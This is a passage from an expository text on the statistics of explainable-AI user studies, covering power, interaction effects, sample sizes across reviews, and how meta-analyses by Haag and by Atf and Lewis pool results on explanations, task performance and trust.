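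A small study would probably have detected only the favorable effect. With 15 people per group, an effect of 0.9 standard deviations is significant about two times in three, but an effect of 0.2 is significant only 8 percent of the time. The larger sample also makes the null result on ordinary apartments more informative. Its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.1 to +0.2 standard deviations, whereas with two groups of 15 it would extend 0.7 on either side of the estimate.

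In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that some groups were worse at catching mistakes, a result they had not predicted. They registered it as a prediction for their second experiment, with 750 new people and lower prices, and found it again, with an effect of about 0.34. People in the first experiment also reported more confidence in the transparent two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box (d = 0.23), but in the second the difference was only 0.07 and not significant.

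In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model. Transparency then made no measurable difference on the invented apartment, and the interval (about −0.15 to +0.13) excludes effects as large as those in the first two experiments. The researchers suspected that the figures on the screen had distracted people from the odd layout. To test this, they warned half of the 800 participants in the fourth experiment that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the transparent model again did worse without the warning, but the difference was not significant among those who received it.

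Thousands of people took part in these experiments, but they judged only a few apartments. The first two experiments included another unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, for which transparency did not significantly change how far people deviated from the model's prediction. Adding participants makes the result for a particular apartment more precise, but it doesn't show how often transparency would keep people from noticing the model's other mistakes.

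### Recruiting, paying and checking people online

*Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes the usual procedure in detail. The study compared a dashboard of explanations with a chatbot that gave the same explanations. Participants came from Prolific, an online marketplace for research studies.

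Aishwarya first calculated how many people the experiment needed. With more than two groups, researchers often use the effect size f, which is the standard deviation of the group means divided by the standard deviation within groups. For two equal groups, f is half of d, so the chosen f of 0.25 corresponds to a d of 0.5. Aishwarya lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125 because there were four hypotheses. The calculation gave 244 people, and Aishwarya planned for up to 300 in case some had to be excluded.

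An effect size of 0.25 is "medium" by convention, which does not show whether an effect of that size would matter. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues instead ran a small pilot and planned their first experiment to detect a $50,000 difference in how far participants' price estimates were from the model's. Readers can judge whether that is a large amount for a New York apartment.

Aishwarya recruited participants on Prolific, admitting only fluent English speakers who had completed more than 40 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 90 percent. They earned £8 an hour plus 5 pence for each correct final decision on ten loan applications. The bonus was a small incentive, since someone who studied an explanation and became ten percentage points more likely to decide correctly on that application would earn half a penny more on average.

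Bonuses also affect what people try to do. The loan model was right on seven of the ten applications, while participants averaged between 62 and 67 percent, so they would have earned more by copying its predictions every time. In the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the bonus depended on participants' answers to questions about the model, which rewarded them for understanding it.

Attention checks, such as a questionnaire item that tells participants which answer to choose, are meant to catch people who click through without reading. Aishwarya included one in the questionnaire and another disguised as a loan task, and analysed only the responses of people who passed every check. Such checks show that people read the instructions, but not that they thought about the explanations. They also offer little protection against participants who have a chatbot answer for them, since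 it can follow the instruction too.

### A chatbot or a dashboard

The final sample of 245 people first judged each loan application alone, then saw the model's advice and decided again. The control group got the advice without explanations. The dashboard group could open five kinds of explanation in separate tabs. A third group got the same five kinds of explanation from a chatbot by choosing questions with buttons, and a fourth used a version of the chatbot that steered them towards the features they had considered important.

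Participants also ranked the three features that mattered most to their decision. Aishwarya scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the order of the model's SHAP values. The control group averaged 0.79, and all three explanation groups averaged 0.88. These scores are weak evidence of understanding, because participants could have the SHAP chart open while they ranked the features, and the question was about their own reasons. The scores still allow a fair comparison of the chatbot with the dashboard, whose averages probably differ by no more than about 0.03. Self-reported understanding averaged 4.13 out of 5 with the dashboard and 3.95 with the basic chatbot. The interval for that difference runs from 0.47 points in favour of the dashboard to 0.11 in favour of the chatbot, so a large benefit from conversation is unlikely.

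*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports these results and those of 61 more people, who could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4. According to the abstract, conversation can lead to better understanding than a dashboard, but the study's tests do not support this hypothesis.

The explanations had a clearer effect on reliance. When participants had been right at first and the model was wrong, the control group kept the right answer 57 percent of the time on average, compared with 29 percent for the dashboard group, 23 percent for the basic chatbot group and 11 percent for the GPT-4 chatbot group. The GPT-4 group also matched the SHAP order less well than the other explanation groups. However, He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after the other four were complete, as a follow-up that was not preregistered. Because participants were not randomly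 assigned between it and the other groups, the differences may not be due to the chatbot alone.

### Teaching people what an explanation leaves out

The experiment on confident misreadings described earlier showed that people draw conclusions an explanation doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tried to correct such misreadings. They began by interviewing nine people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. One of the explanations was an ICE plot, a set of curves that show how one applicant's score would change as each feature changes. All nine took the steepness or shape of a curve as a sign of how important the feature was to the current score, which the plot does not show. Further explanations did not reliably correct such mistakes.

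The researchers then built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. If a user asks something that the explanation on the screen can't answer, the chatbot says why and provides another explanation that can. They tested it in an online experiment with six groups. Each participant saw either feature-importance charts or ICE plots, and had either no chatbot, a chatbot that only pointed out the explanation's limits, or the full Navigator.

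The planned sample was 53 people per group, again based on an f of 0.25. The researchers recruited 320 people on Prolific, paid them $6.10 for about 15 minutes, and analysed 316 after excluding those who failed two attention checks. Everyone studied two applicants and then answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. Six of the ten questions could not be answered from the explanation, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants gave that response.

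| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot that points out limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-importance chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE plot | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

All the differences within each row are significant. The Navigator also improved scores on the four questions that the explanation did answer, from 67.6 to 80.4 percent for the feature-importance chart. Choosing "cannot tell" indiscriminately would have lowered these scores, so the chatbots' repeated reminders of what an explanation could not show probably didn't just teach participants to choose that option more often.

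Part of the gain may come from extra time and practice. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each applicant and took about 16 minutes in total, compared with 10 for those without one. Users of the two chatbots asked similar numbers of questions (11.4 and 12.1 per person), so the comparison between them is stronger evidence that the complementary explanations helped.

### Finding the faulty step

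In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied how best to present a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before giving an answer. They recruited 129 students through class announcements at two American universities and analysed data from 125 of them.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four formats: plain text, interactive text, lines of simplified code, or a graph with the steps as connected nodes. The three interactive formats also had a summary of the problem and colour-coded quantities. Each student judged whether each of ten solutions to school mathematics problems was correct and identified the faulty step in any that was wrong.

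| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent on the first measure, higher than the average for any format. Finding the faulty step is a better test because guessing is much less successful when solutions have four to seven steps. Students did significantly better on this measure with all three interactive formats than with plain text, most clearly with the graph (p < 0.001). Zhou and colleagues found no significant differences in time when they compared pairs of formats.

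The published analysis has at least one error. It reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12, for all three measures, which is almost impossible with real data. The comparisons between pairs of formats are safer to rely on, since their statistics differ between accuracy and faulty steps. But they don't show which feature helped, because the interactive formats differed from plain text in several ways. The graph's lead over the other two interactive formats is also uncertain, since Zhou and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy among the three.

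### Twelve police officers and 180 lay people

The students and most of the online participants had no professional experience of the task. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, ran nearly the same preregistered experiment with specialists and with lay people. The specialists were 12 retired Dutch police officers. The researchers recruited 209 lay people on Prolific and kept 180 after attention checks, close to the 179 required by a power analysis with an effect size of f = 0.25.

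In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose which area on a map the police should patrol. They then saw an AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. The assistant gave no explanation, a text explanation, a visual one, or a hybrid of the two. The main question was whether explanations led to appropriate trust. The simplest of several measures was whether people followed correct recommendations and rejected wrong ones.

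Neither study found that any type of explanation improved appropriate trust. The officers' result adds little to the lay result because, with about three officers per condition, a difference between two conditions had to be about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant. The lay study, with 45 people per condition, was far more precise, but it could still have missed a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

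The studies had different results for self-reported trust in the assistant. On a scale from −100 to 100, officers with hybrid explanations averaged 61, and the other officers averaged 41. Mehrotra and colleagues describe the officers' trust as significantly higher but report no test of it. One officer in the group without explanations considered AI in policing "fundamentally wrong" and had rated his or her initial trust at 2 out of 10. In a group of about three, one such person can account for much of the difference. Among lay people, trust did not differ significantly by explanation type (p = 0.479).

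Even a reliable difference between the two studies would not show that police experience caused it. The officers were all between 65 and 70, while most of the lay people were under 35. The officers also rated their knowledge of AI higher and did the experiment in Dutch instead of English.

Lay people who saw visual or hybrid explanations rated them as more useful than the group without explanations rated what they had seen. This result is less certain than its p-value (below 0.005) suggests. The published test has 1,436 degrees of freedom, which fits 180 people giving eight ratings each, so the researchers seem to have treated each person's eight ratings as if they came from eight different people.

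The written answers suggest that the two groups used the assistant differently. By the researchers' count, 75 percent of the officers took an analytical approach, and many used the assistant to confirm their own judgment. Among lay people, 42 percent simply followed its recommendation. Two groups can therefore show the same average effect while behaving differently, and improving the interface might require different changes for each group.

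### Why interactions need so many people

To show that an explanation affects specialists and lay people differently, researchers have to test for a statistical interaction, which means that the effect of one variable, such as the interface, depends on another, such as expertise.

Suppose N people take part in the loan experiment, half of them experts, and half of each group see counterfactuals. The average benefit of the counterfactuals is the difference between two groups of N/2. If scores have a standard deviation of SD, its standard error is

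SD × √(2/N + 2/N) = 2 × SD / √N

To estimate the interaction, the researcher calculates the benefit separately for experts and novices and subtracts one from the other. This involves four groups of N/4, so the standard error is

SD × √(4/N + 4/N + 4/N + 4/N) = 4 × SD / √N

The interaction has twice the standard error of the average benefit, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many people. If the interaction is also half as large as the average benefit, detecting it takes 16 times as many. The table shows the total number of people needed for 80 percent power when counterfactuals add two correct answers on average and the standard deviation is four.

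| Benefit for experts | Benefit for novices | People needed to detect the average benefit | People needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 answers | 0 answers | about 130 | about 130 |
| 3 answers | 1 answer | about 130 | about 500 |
| 2.5 answers | 1.5 answers | about 130 | about 2,000 |

An interaction is as easy to detect as the average benefit only when the interface helps one group a lot and the other not at all. In the middle row, experts benefit three times as much as novices, but an experiment with 30 people would detect this difference only about 10 percent of the time.

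These figures assume equal numbers of experts and novices, which online samples rarely have. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 22.5 percent of participants had a background in machine learning. With that share, the figure in the middle row would rise to about 700 people, or to about 1,400 if only one in ten were an expert.

The size of the smaller group limits how precisely a study can compare two groups, as the policing studies show. With three officers and 45 lay people per condition, an estimate of how differently hybrid explanations affect officers and lay people would have a margin of error of about 1.65 standard deviations. Recruiting a million more lay people would reduce it only to 1.6.

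Even an experiment with 800 participants may be too small to give a clear result. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the warning removed the harm caused by transparency, because the harm was significant without the warning and not significant with it. That comparison does not test whether the warning changed the size of the harm. An approximate test based on the published statistics, which assumes that answers varied equally in all four groups, shows that the warning reduced the harm significantly for one of the two unusual apartments (p of about 0.01) but not significantly for the other (p of about 0.18). The evidence for their explanation is therefore weaker than it first appears.

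Interactions are much easier to detect when each participant provides data for both sides of the comparison. In the Navigator study, the chatbots helped more with questions that the explanation could not answer than with those it could. This interaction was very clear (p < 0.001) because every participant answered both kinds of question. The study used separate groups to test whether the benefit differed between feature-importance charts and ICE plots. Xuan and colleagues found no significant difference, but with about 53 people per group, they could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 0.8 standard deviations or more.

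### A precise answer about whom?

Because researchers divide participants among conditions, even an experiment with several hundred participants can give imprecise estimates of the differences between conditions. The last column below shows roughly how far the 95 percent interval extends on either side of the estimated difference between two conditions, in standard deviations.

| Study | People analysed | People per condition | Margin |
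|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 125 | about 31 | ±0.51 |
| Mehrotra and colleagues, lay people | 180 | 45 | ±0.42 |
| Xuan and colleagues | 316 | about 53 | ±0.39 |
| Aishwarya | 245 | about 61 | ±0.36 |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, first experiment | 1,250 | about 250 | ±0.18 |

All five studies are more precise than one with two groups of 15, but only the apartment experiment can measure small effects well.

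The margin of error also accounts only for chance variation among people like the participants. Suppose counterfactual explanations improve lay people's scores by 0.6 standard deviations but loan officers' scores by only 0.2. An online experiment with 500 lay people will give an estimate near 0.6 with a margin of 0.18, so its range will almost always exclude the true value of 0.2 for loan officers. The range from an experiment with 30 loan officers will usually include 0.2, but its margin of 0.7 is too wide to show whether the interface helps them.

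Online participants also have less reason to read carefully than someone whose own loan or patient is at stake. Twelve of the lay people in the policing study wrote that when an explanation was hard to follow, they went along with the assistant because checking it was too much work. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies in which Mechanical Turk workers with good records were as attentive and honest as commercial survey panels and university students. Even attentive workers can't substitute for doctors or engineers, though, because experts' knowledge of the task can change how they use an explanation.

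Lay people are the right participants for studies of some interfaces. Most people who apply for a loan or a higher credit limit have no training in machine learning, and 71 percent of the participants in the Navigator study reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. Those participants differed from real applicants mainly in having nothing to lose.

A bank developing a tool for specialists such as loan officers could first run a large online experiment to discard interfaces that confuse almost everyone, then test the remaining ones on loan officers. A within-subjects study, in which each officer uses every interface, would need fewer officers. If using one interface affects how officers respond to the next too much for that to work, the bank could run the study jointly with other banks to recruit enough participants.

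## What reviews and meta-analyses find across studies

Even a large experiment tests only a few interfaces on one or two tasks. To find out whether a result holds more widely, researchers do systematic reviews. They search databases with fixed terms, select studies by criteria set in advance, and record the same details about each one. If the studies are similar enough, they can also combine the numerical results into one estimate in a meta-analysis.

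### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most papers on explainable AI present no evidence from users. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of papers and preprints. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7 percent) included a human study.

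Suh and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for "XAI" or for a word such as "explainable" or "interpretable" next to "AI" or "machine learning". They then kept only papers in which a word such as "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of the remaining 253 papers. Sixteen were off topic, 109 had no human evaluation and 128 had one.

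The second step probably missed many studies. The list of terms did not include "study" or "participants", so it would not match an abstract that mentioned "a user study with 200 participants", or a paper that described its experiment only in the main text. Another review, discussed below, found 220 user studies published by July 2022, which is already well above 128. The total of 18,254 also includes papers that did not need a user study, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, although Suh and colleagues think these are a small minority.

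Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine studies out of ten, the share would be only 7 percent. But reviewers who read every paper in a smaller sample have found higher shares. Suh and colleagues cite a survey by Nauta and others in which one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences evaluated explanations with users, and a review in which eight of 25 papers on reinforcement learning did. The 0.7 percent figure is therefore best treated as a lower bound. All three figures support the conclusion that most researchers who propose explanations do not test them on people.

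Thirteen of the 128 studies did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

### Sample sizes and the claims built on them

In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), Peters and Carman reviewed 220 user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022. In 194 of them (88.2 percent), the researchers gave no reason for their sample size, whether a power calculation, a rule of thumb, a limited budget, saturation or anything else. The 26 studies with a stated reason tended to have larger samples (p = 0.009).

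Peters and Carman also checked how broadly each paper stated its conclusions. They classed a conclusion as restricted if it was about the participants or a specific population ("participants preferred shorter explanations") and as generalised if it was about people or users at large ("users prefer shorter explanations"). They found that 150 papers (68.2 percent) generalised, and 127 of those gave no reason for their sample size. The standard is strict, since one sentence in the present tense was enough to class a whole paper as generalised. Some of these papers may have overgeneralised only in their wording.

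Broad claims would be less worrying if they came from larger studies. Among the 126 purely quantitative papers, Peters and Carman found no significant link between broader claims and larger samples (p = 0.061). The link became significant when they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed (p = 0.027), but its strength was similar in both sets. If each paper with broader claims is paired with each paper with restricted claims, the paper with broader claims has the larger sample in 62 percent of pairs in the full set and 65 percent in the peer-reviewed set. These results suggest a modest link but do not firmly establish it.

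Even a large sample does not justify a broad claim if the participants are too similar. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), Peters and Carman examined over 200 user studies and found that most sampled only Western populations but drew more general conclusions. In the earlier review, 107 of the 152 studies aimed only at lay users did not report asking participants about their technical background.

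In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study across 82 studies. About half of the purely quantitative studies (21) had 16 participants or fewer. With 16 people split into two equal groups, a difference must exceed about 1.07 standard deviations to be statistically significant.

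Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 121 studies covering a wider range of systems, including search engines and recommendation tools. The studies had between 3 and 680 participants, with an average of 95. A few large studies raise that average considerably, and 81 of the 121 had fewer than 100 participants.

The healthcare samples are probably smaller because nearly all the healthcare studies involved people with medical training, and clinicians are hard to recruit. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, found the same pattern across several fields. Studies with expert users averaged 24 participants, compared with 141 for lay people who were the intended users and 165 for lay people who were not. Individual studies therefore give the least precise results about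 the people whose decisions matter most in medicine or law, which is a good reason to combine studies.

### How a meta-analysis combines results

Studies use different tests, so a meta-analyst first converts each result to a common scale, usually the standardised mean difference. This is Cohen's d, often with a small correction. In small samples, d is slightly too large on average, and Hedges' g corrects for this:

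g ≈ d × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

With 15 people per group, the correction reduces d by about 3 percent. It does not correct the much larger exaggeration from selecting significant findings.

The meta-analyst then weights the studies by their precision. Each weight w is 1 divided by the squared standard error, so a study with half the standard error of another counts four times as much. Suppose three laboratories run the loan experiment, comparing people who see counterfactual explanations with people who see none.

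| Laboratory | People per group | Effect (g) | Standard error | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 6.8 | 22% |
| B | 20 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 10.0 | 32% |
| C | 30 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 14.7 | 47% |

The pooled effect is the weighted average:

(6.8 × 0.90 + 10.0 × 0.10 + 14.7 × 0.40) / (6.8 + 10.0 + 14.7) ≈ 0.41

The standard error of the pooled estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, or 1/√31.5 ≈ 0.18, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.76. With a standard deviation of 4, the estimate corresponds to about 1.7 more correct answers out of 20. Only laboratory A had a significant result on its own, but the three results together provide reasonable evidence of a benefit.

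This calculation assumes that all three laboratories were measuring the same true effect. To check that assumption, the analyst computes Q, which adds up each study's squared distance from the pooled effect, multiplied by its weight. Here Q is about 2.6. If the studies differed only by chance, Q would average 2, which is the number of studies minus one. The statistic I² expresses the excess as a share of Q:

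I² = (Q − 2) / Q = 0.6 / 2.6 ≈ 23%

About a quarter of the variation between the results exceeds what we would expect from chance, but three studies are far too few to estimate this share well.

Analysts use a random-effects model when the true effect probably differs between studies, for example because one laboratory used harder questions. The model estimates the average of the true effects. It adds the estimated variance of those effects to each study's squared standard error, which makes the studies' weights more equal. In the example, the average barely changes, to 0.42. But the Knapp-Hartung adjustment, a common way to account for uncertainty about how much the true effects vary, widens the interval to about −0.5 to 1.3. Three small studies are too few to estimate the average of varied effects with much precision, even if they can estimate a single shared effect fairly precisely.

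### Explanations and task performance

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 papers, using a random-effects model with this adjustment. In every study, participants made decisions that were either right or wrong, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan, and the outcome was the share they got right. Haag compared people who were given both an AI system's predictions and explanations with two kinds of control group.

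| AI with explanations compared with | Participants | Pooled effect (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| AI predictions alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

The effect of 0.52 combines the benefits of the predictions and the explanations, so some of it could come from participants who simply copied a good model. The comparison with AI predictions alone shows that the explanations added very little. In the loan experiment, an effect of 0.09 would be about a third of one additional correct answer out of 20. A single experiment would need nearly 2,000 people per group to detect that effect with 80 percent power.

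An average this small could combine large benefits from some explanations with harm from others. Haag looked for such differences by type of explanation. Compared with AI alone, the pooled effect was 0.11 for feature-importance explanations, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for feature importance was significant, but the three types did not differ significantly in a direct test (p = 0.49). Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance. This conclusion is too strong, because the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so a modest benefit or a modest harm remains possible.

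In the comparison with AI alone, much of the disagreement between studies came from a few unusual results. When Haag removed the five most extreme of the 68 results, I² fell from 50 to 15 percent, while the pooled effect stayed at about 0.10. In the comparison with no support, removing three extreme results left I² at 84 percent. More disagreement is expected there because the benefit of an AI's predictions depends on how much better the AI is than the person, which varies from task to task.

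Haag also rated each study's risk of bias with RoB 2, a standard tool for randomised trials. It covers random assignment, departures from the planned procedure, missing data, measurement and selective reporting. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

In the comparison with AI alone, the reported benefit of explanations rose with the risk of bias. It was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones, and the differences were significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and was no longer significant (95 percent interval −0.01 to 0.15). This drop matters less than how small the effect was to begin with. With or without the high-risk studies, the average benefit is probably between zero and 0.16.

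The pattern is a reason for caution, but it does not prove that poor methods caused the larger effects. Only four studies were in the high-risk group, and they may have differed from the others in their tasks or participants. In the comparison with no support, the low-risk studies had a larger effect (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37), although the difference was not significant. The risk ratings are also debatable, because Haag counted missing tests for baseline differences against a study, and such tests are not informative after proper random assignment.

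These results measure people's performance, not their understanding of the model. Haag excluded studies that asked participants to predict what the model would do, which is the most common test of objective understanding. Explanations can affect performance and understanding differently, as they did in the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. The pooled effect of 0.09 is therefore good evidence that adding explanations to an AI's predictions does little, on average, for the accuracy of decisions, but not that explanations fail to teach people how a model works.

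### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled correlations from 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95 percent interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Atf and Lewis call this "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak on the scale they cite, which classes correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. Differences in explainability account for about 4 percent of the variation in trust (0.196 squared).

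The narrow interval describes only the average. I² was 78 percent, and the estimated variance of the true correlations was 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of them lie between 0.01 and 0.38. So explainability and trust may be almost unrelated in one setting and clearly related in another.

A correlation also does not establish cause. People who already trust a system may describe it as easier to understand, and a pleasant design could raise ratings of both trust and ease of understanding. Thirty of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and Atf and Lewis do not explain how they obtained correlations from those studies.

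With those reservations, the result can be roughly compared with Haag's. In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.196 would correspond to a d of about 0.4, more than four times the 0.09 that Haag found for performance. Similarly, in many of the experiments described earlier, explanations changed how people felt about a system more than what they could do with it. But greater trust is an improvement only when the system is trustworthy, and a correlation between explainability and trust cannot show whether it was.

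### When studies measure different things

Standardising puts results on the same numerical scale even when they measure different things. A researcher could convert a score on 20 prediction questions and a rating of "I understand the model" into values of g and average them, but the average would describe neither objective nor self-reported understanding.

Researchers who study explanations rarely use the same measures. Kim and colleagues reviewed 73 papers, which together evaluated 30 different properties of explanations and AI systems. Of the 77 user studies in those papers, 46 measured trust in the system and 31 measured understanding of it. Only 19 of the 73 papers used an evaluation framework, such as a published questionnaire, that at least one other study in the sample also used. The rest used their own measures or ones adapted from a study that appeared only once.

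Even studies that used the same questionnaire often used different versions of it. Four papers used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman and colleagues. Two of them used eight of the nine original items with a five-point scale, one used five items with a seven-point scale, and one did not specify the items or the scale.

Kim and colleagues tried to determine from the studies they collected whether explanations are better than no explanations. Some studies found a benefit, some found none, and others found one only for certain measures or groups of users. Because the studies didn't share common measures, the reviewers could not tell how much of this disagreement came from the explanations and how much from the ways researchers had tested them.

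A standardized effect size also depends on how much participants' scores vary. Suppose counterfactual explanations raise the average score by two correct answers in each of two experiments. One recruits a varied group of adults, whose scores have a standard deviation of 4, so the effect is 0.5. The other recruits computer science students, whose scores have a standard deviation of 3, so the effect is 0.67. A meta-analyst would see the studies disagree, although the explanations taught both groups the same amount. If both experiments had used the same 20 questions, the analyst could avoid this by pooling the differences in the number of correct answers.

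Control conditions also vary. Haag had to treat all AI support without explanations as one condition, although some systems gave only a prediction and others added a confidence score. Explanations may add less when people already see a confidence score.

### Results that never reach the analysis

A meta-analysis can include only the results that researchers make available. Publication bias arises when studies with significant results are more likely to be published than those without. Researchers may not bother to write up a null result, or journals may reject it.

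In the example with three laboratories, if laboratory B does not publish its effect of 0.10, the pooled effect rises from 0.41 to 0.56. I² falls from 23 to 14 percent, so the two remaining studies also seem to agree better. Readers could not tell from the published results that a study was missing.

With more studies, analysts can look for indirect signs of publication bias, often by drawing a funnel plot of each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, and large ones should cluster near it. If small studies with low or negative effects are missing, one side of the funnel has a gap. Atf and Lewis judged their plot symmetrical and concluded that there was little publication bias.

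Haag used Egger's test, which checks for the same asymmetry by fitting a line:

effect = a + b × standard error

Here a is the effect expected in an extremely large study, and b measures how much the effect grows as studies become less precise. Without small-study bias, b should be close to zero. For the comparison with AI alone, Haag found b = 0.27, with a 95 percent interval from −0.54 to 1.07 (p = 0.52), and concluded that selective publication was unlikely to have biased the results.

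The test found no clear sign of publication bias, but given the interval, it could easily have missed serious bias. A study with 15 people per group has a standard error of about 0.37, so a b of 1.07 would mean that such studies overstate the effect by about 0.4, more than four times the pooled effect of 0.09. Asymmetry can also have causes other than publication bias. For example, small studies may use experts or longer training, which could produce larger effects.

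Results can also go missing from published papers. A researcher who measures five outcomes may report only the significant ones in detail. Others leave out the numbers needed for pooling. Haag wrote to researchers whose papers did not give a standard deviation for task performance and had to exclude eight papers because nobody replied. Preregistration helps with selective reporting because a meta-analyst can check the plan and ask for any missing outcomes. Publishing the mean, standard deviation and number of people for every condition, or the data themselves, would solve the problem of missing numbers with almost no extra work.

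These obstacles matter most for objective understanding, which neither meta-analysis pooled. Haag excluded 15 papers at the final stage of selection because they asked people to predict a model's output. A meta-analysis of understanding could start with those papers if their tests are similar enough and they report the numbers needed to combine their results.
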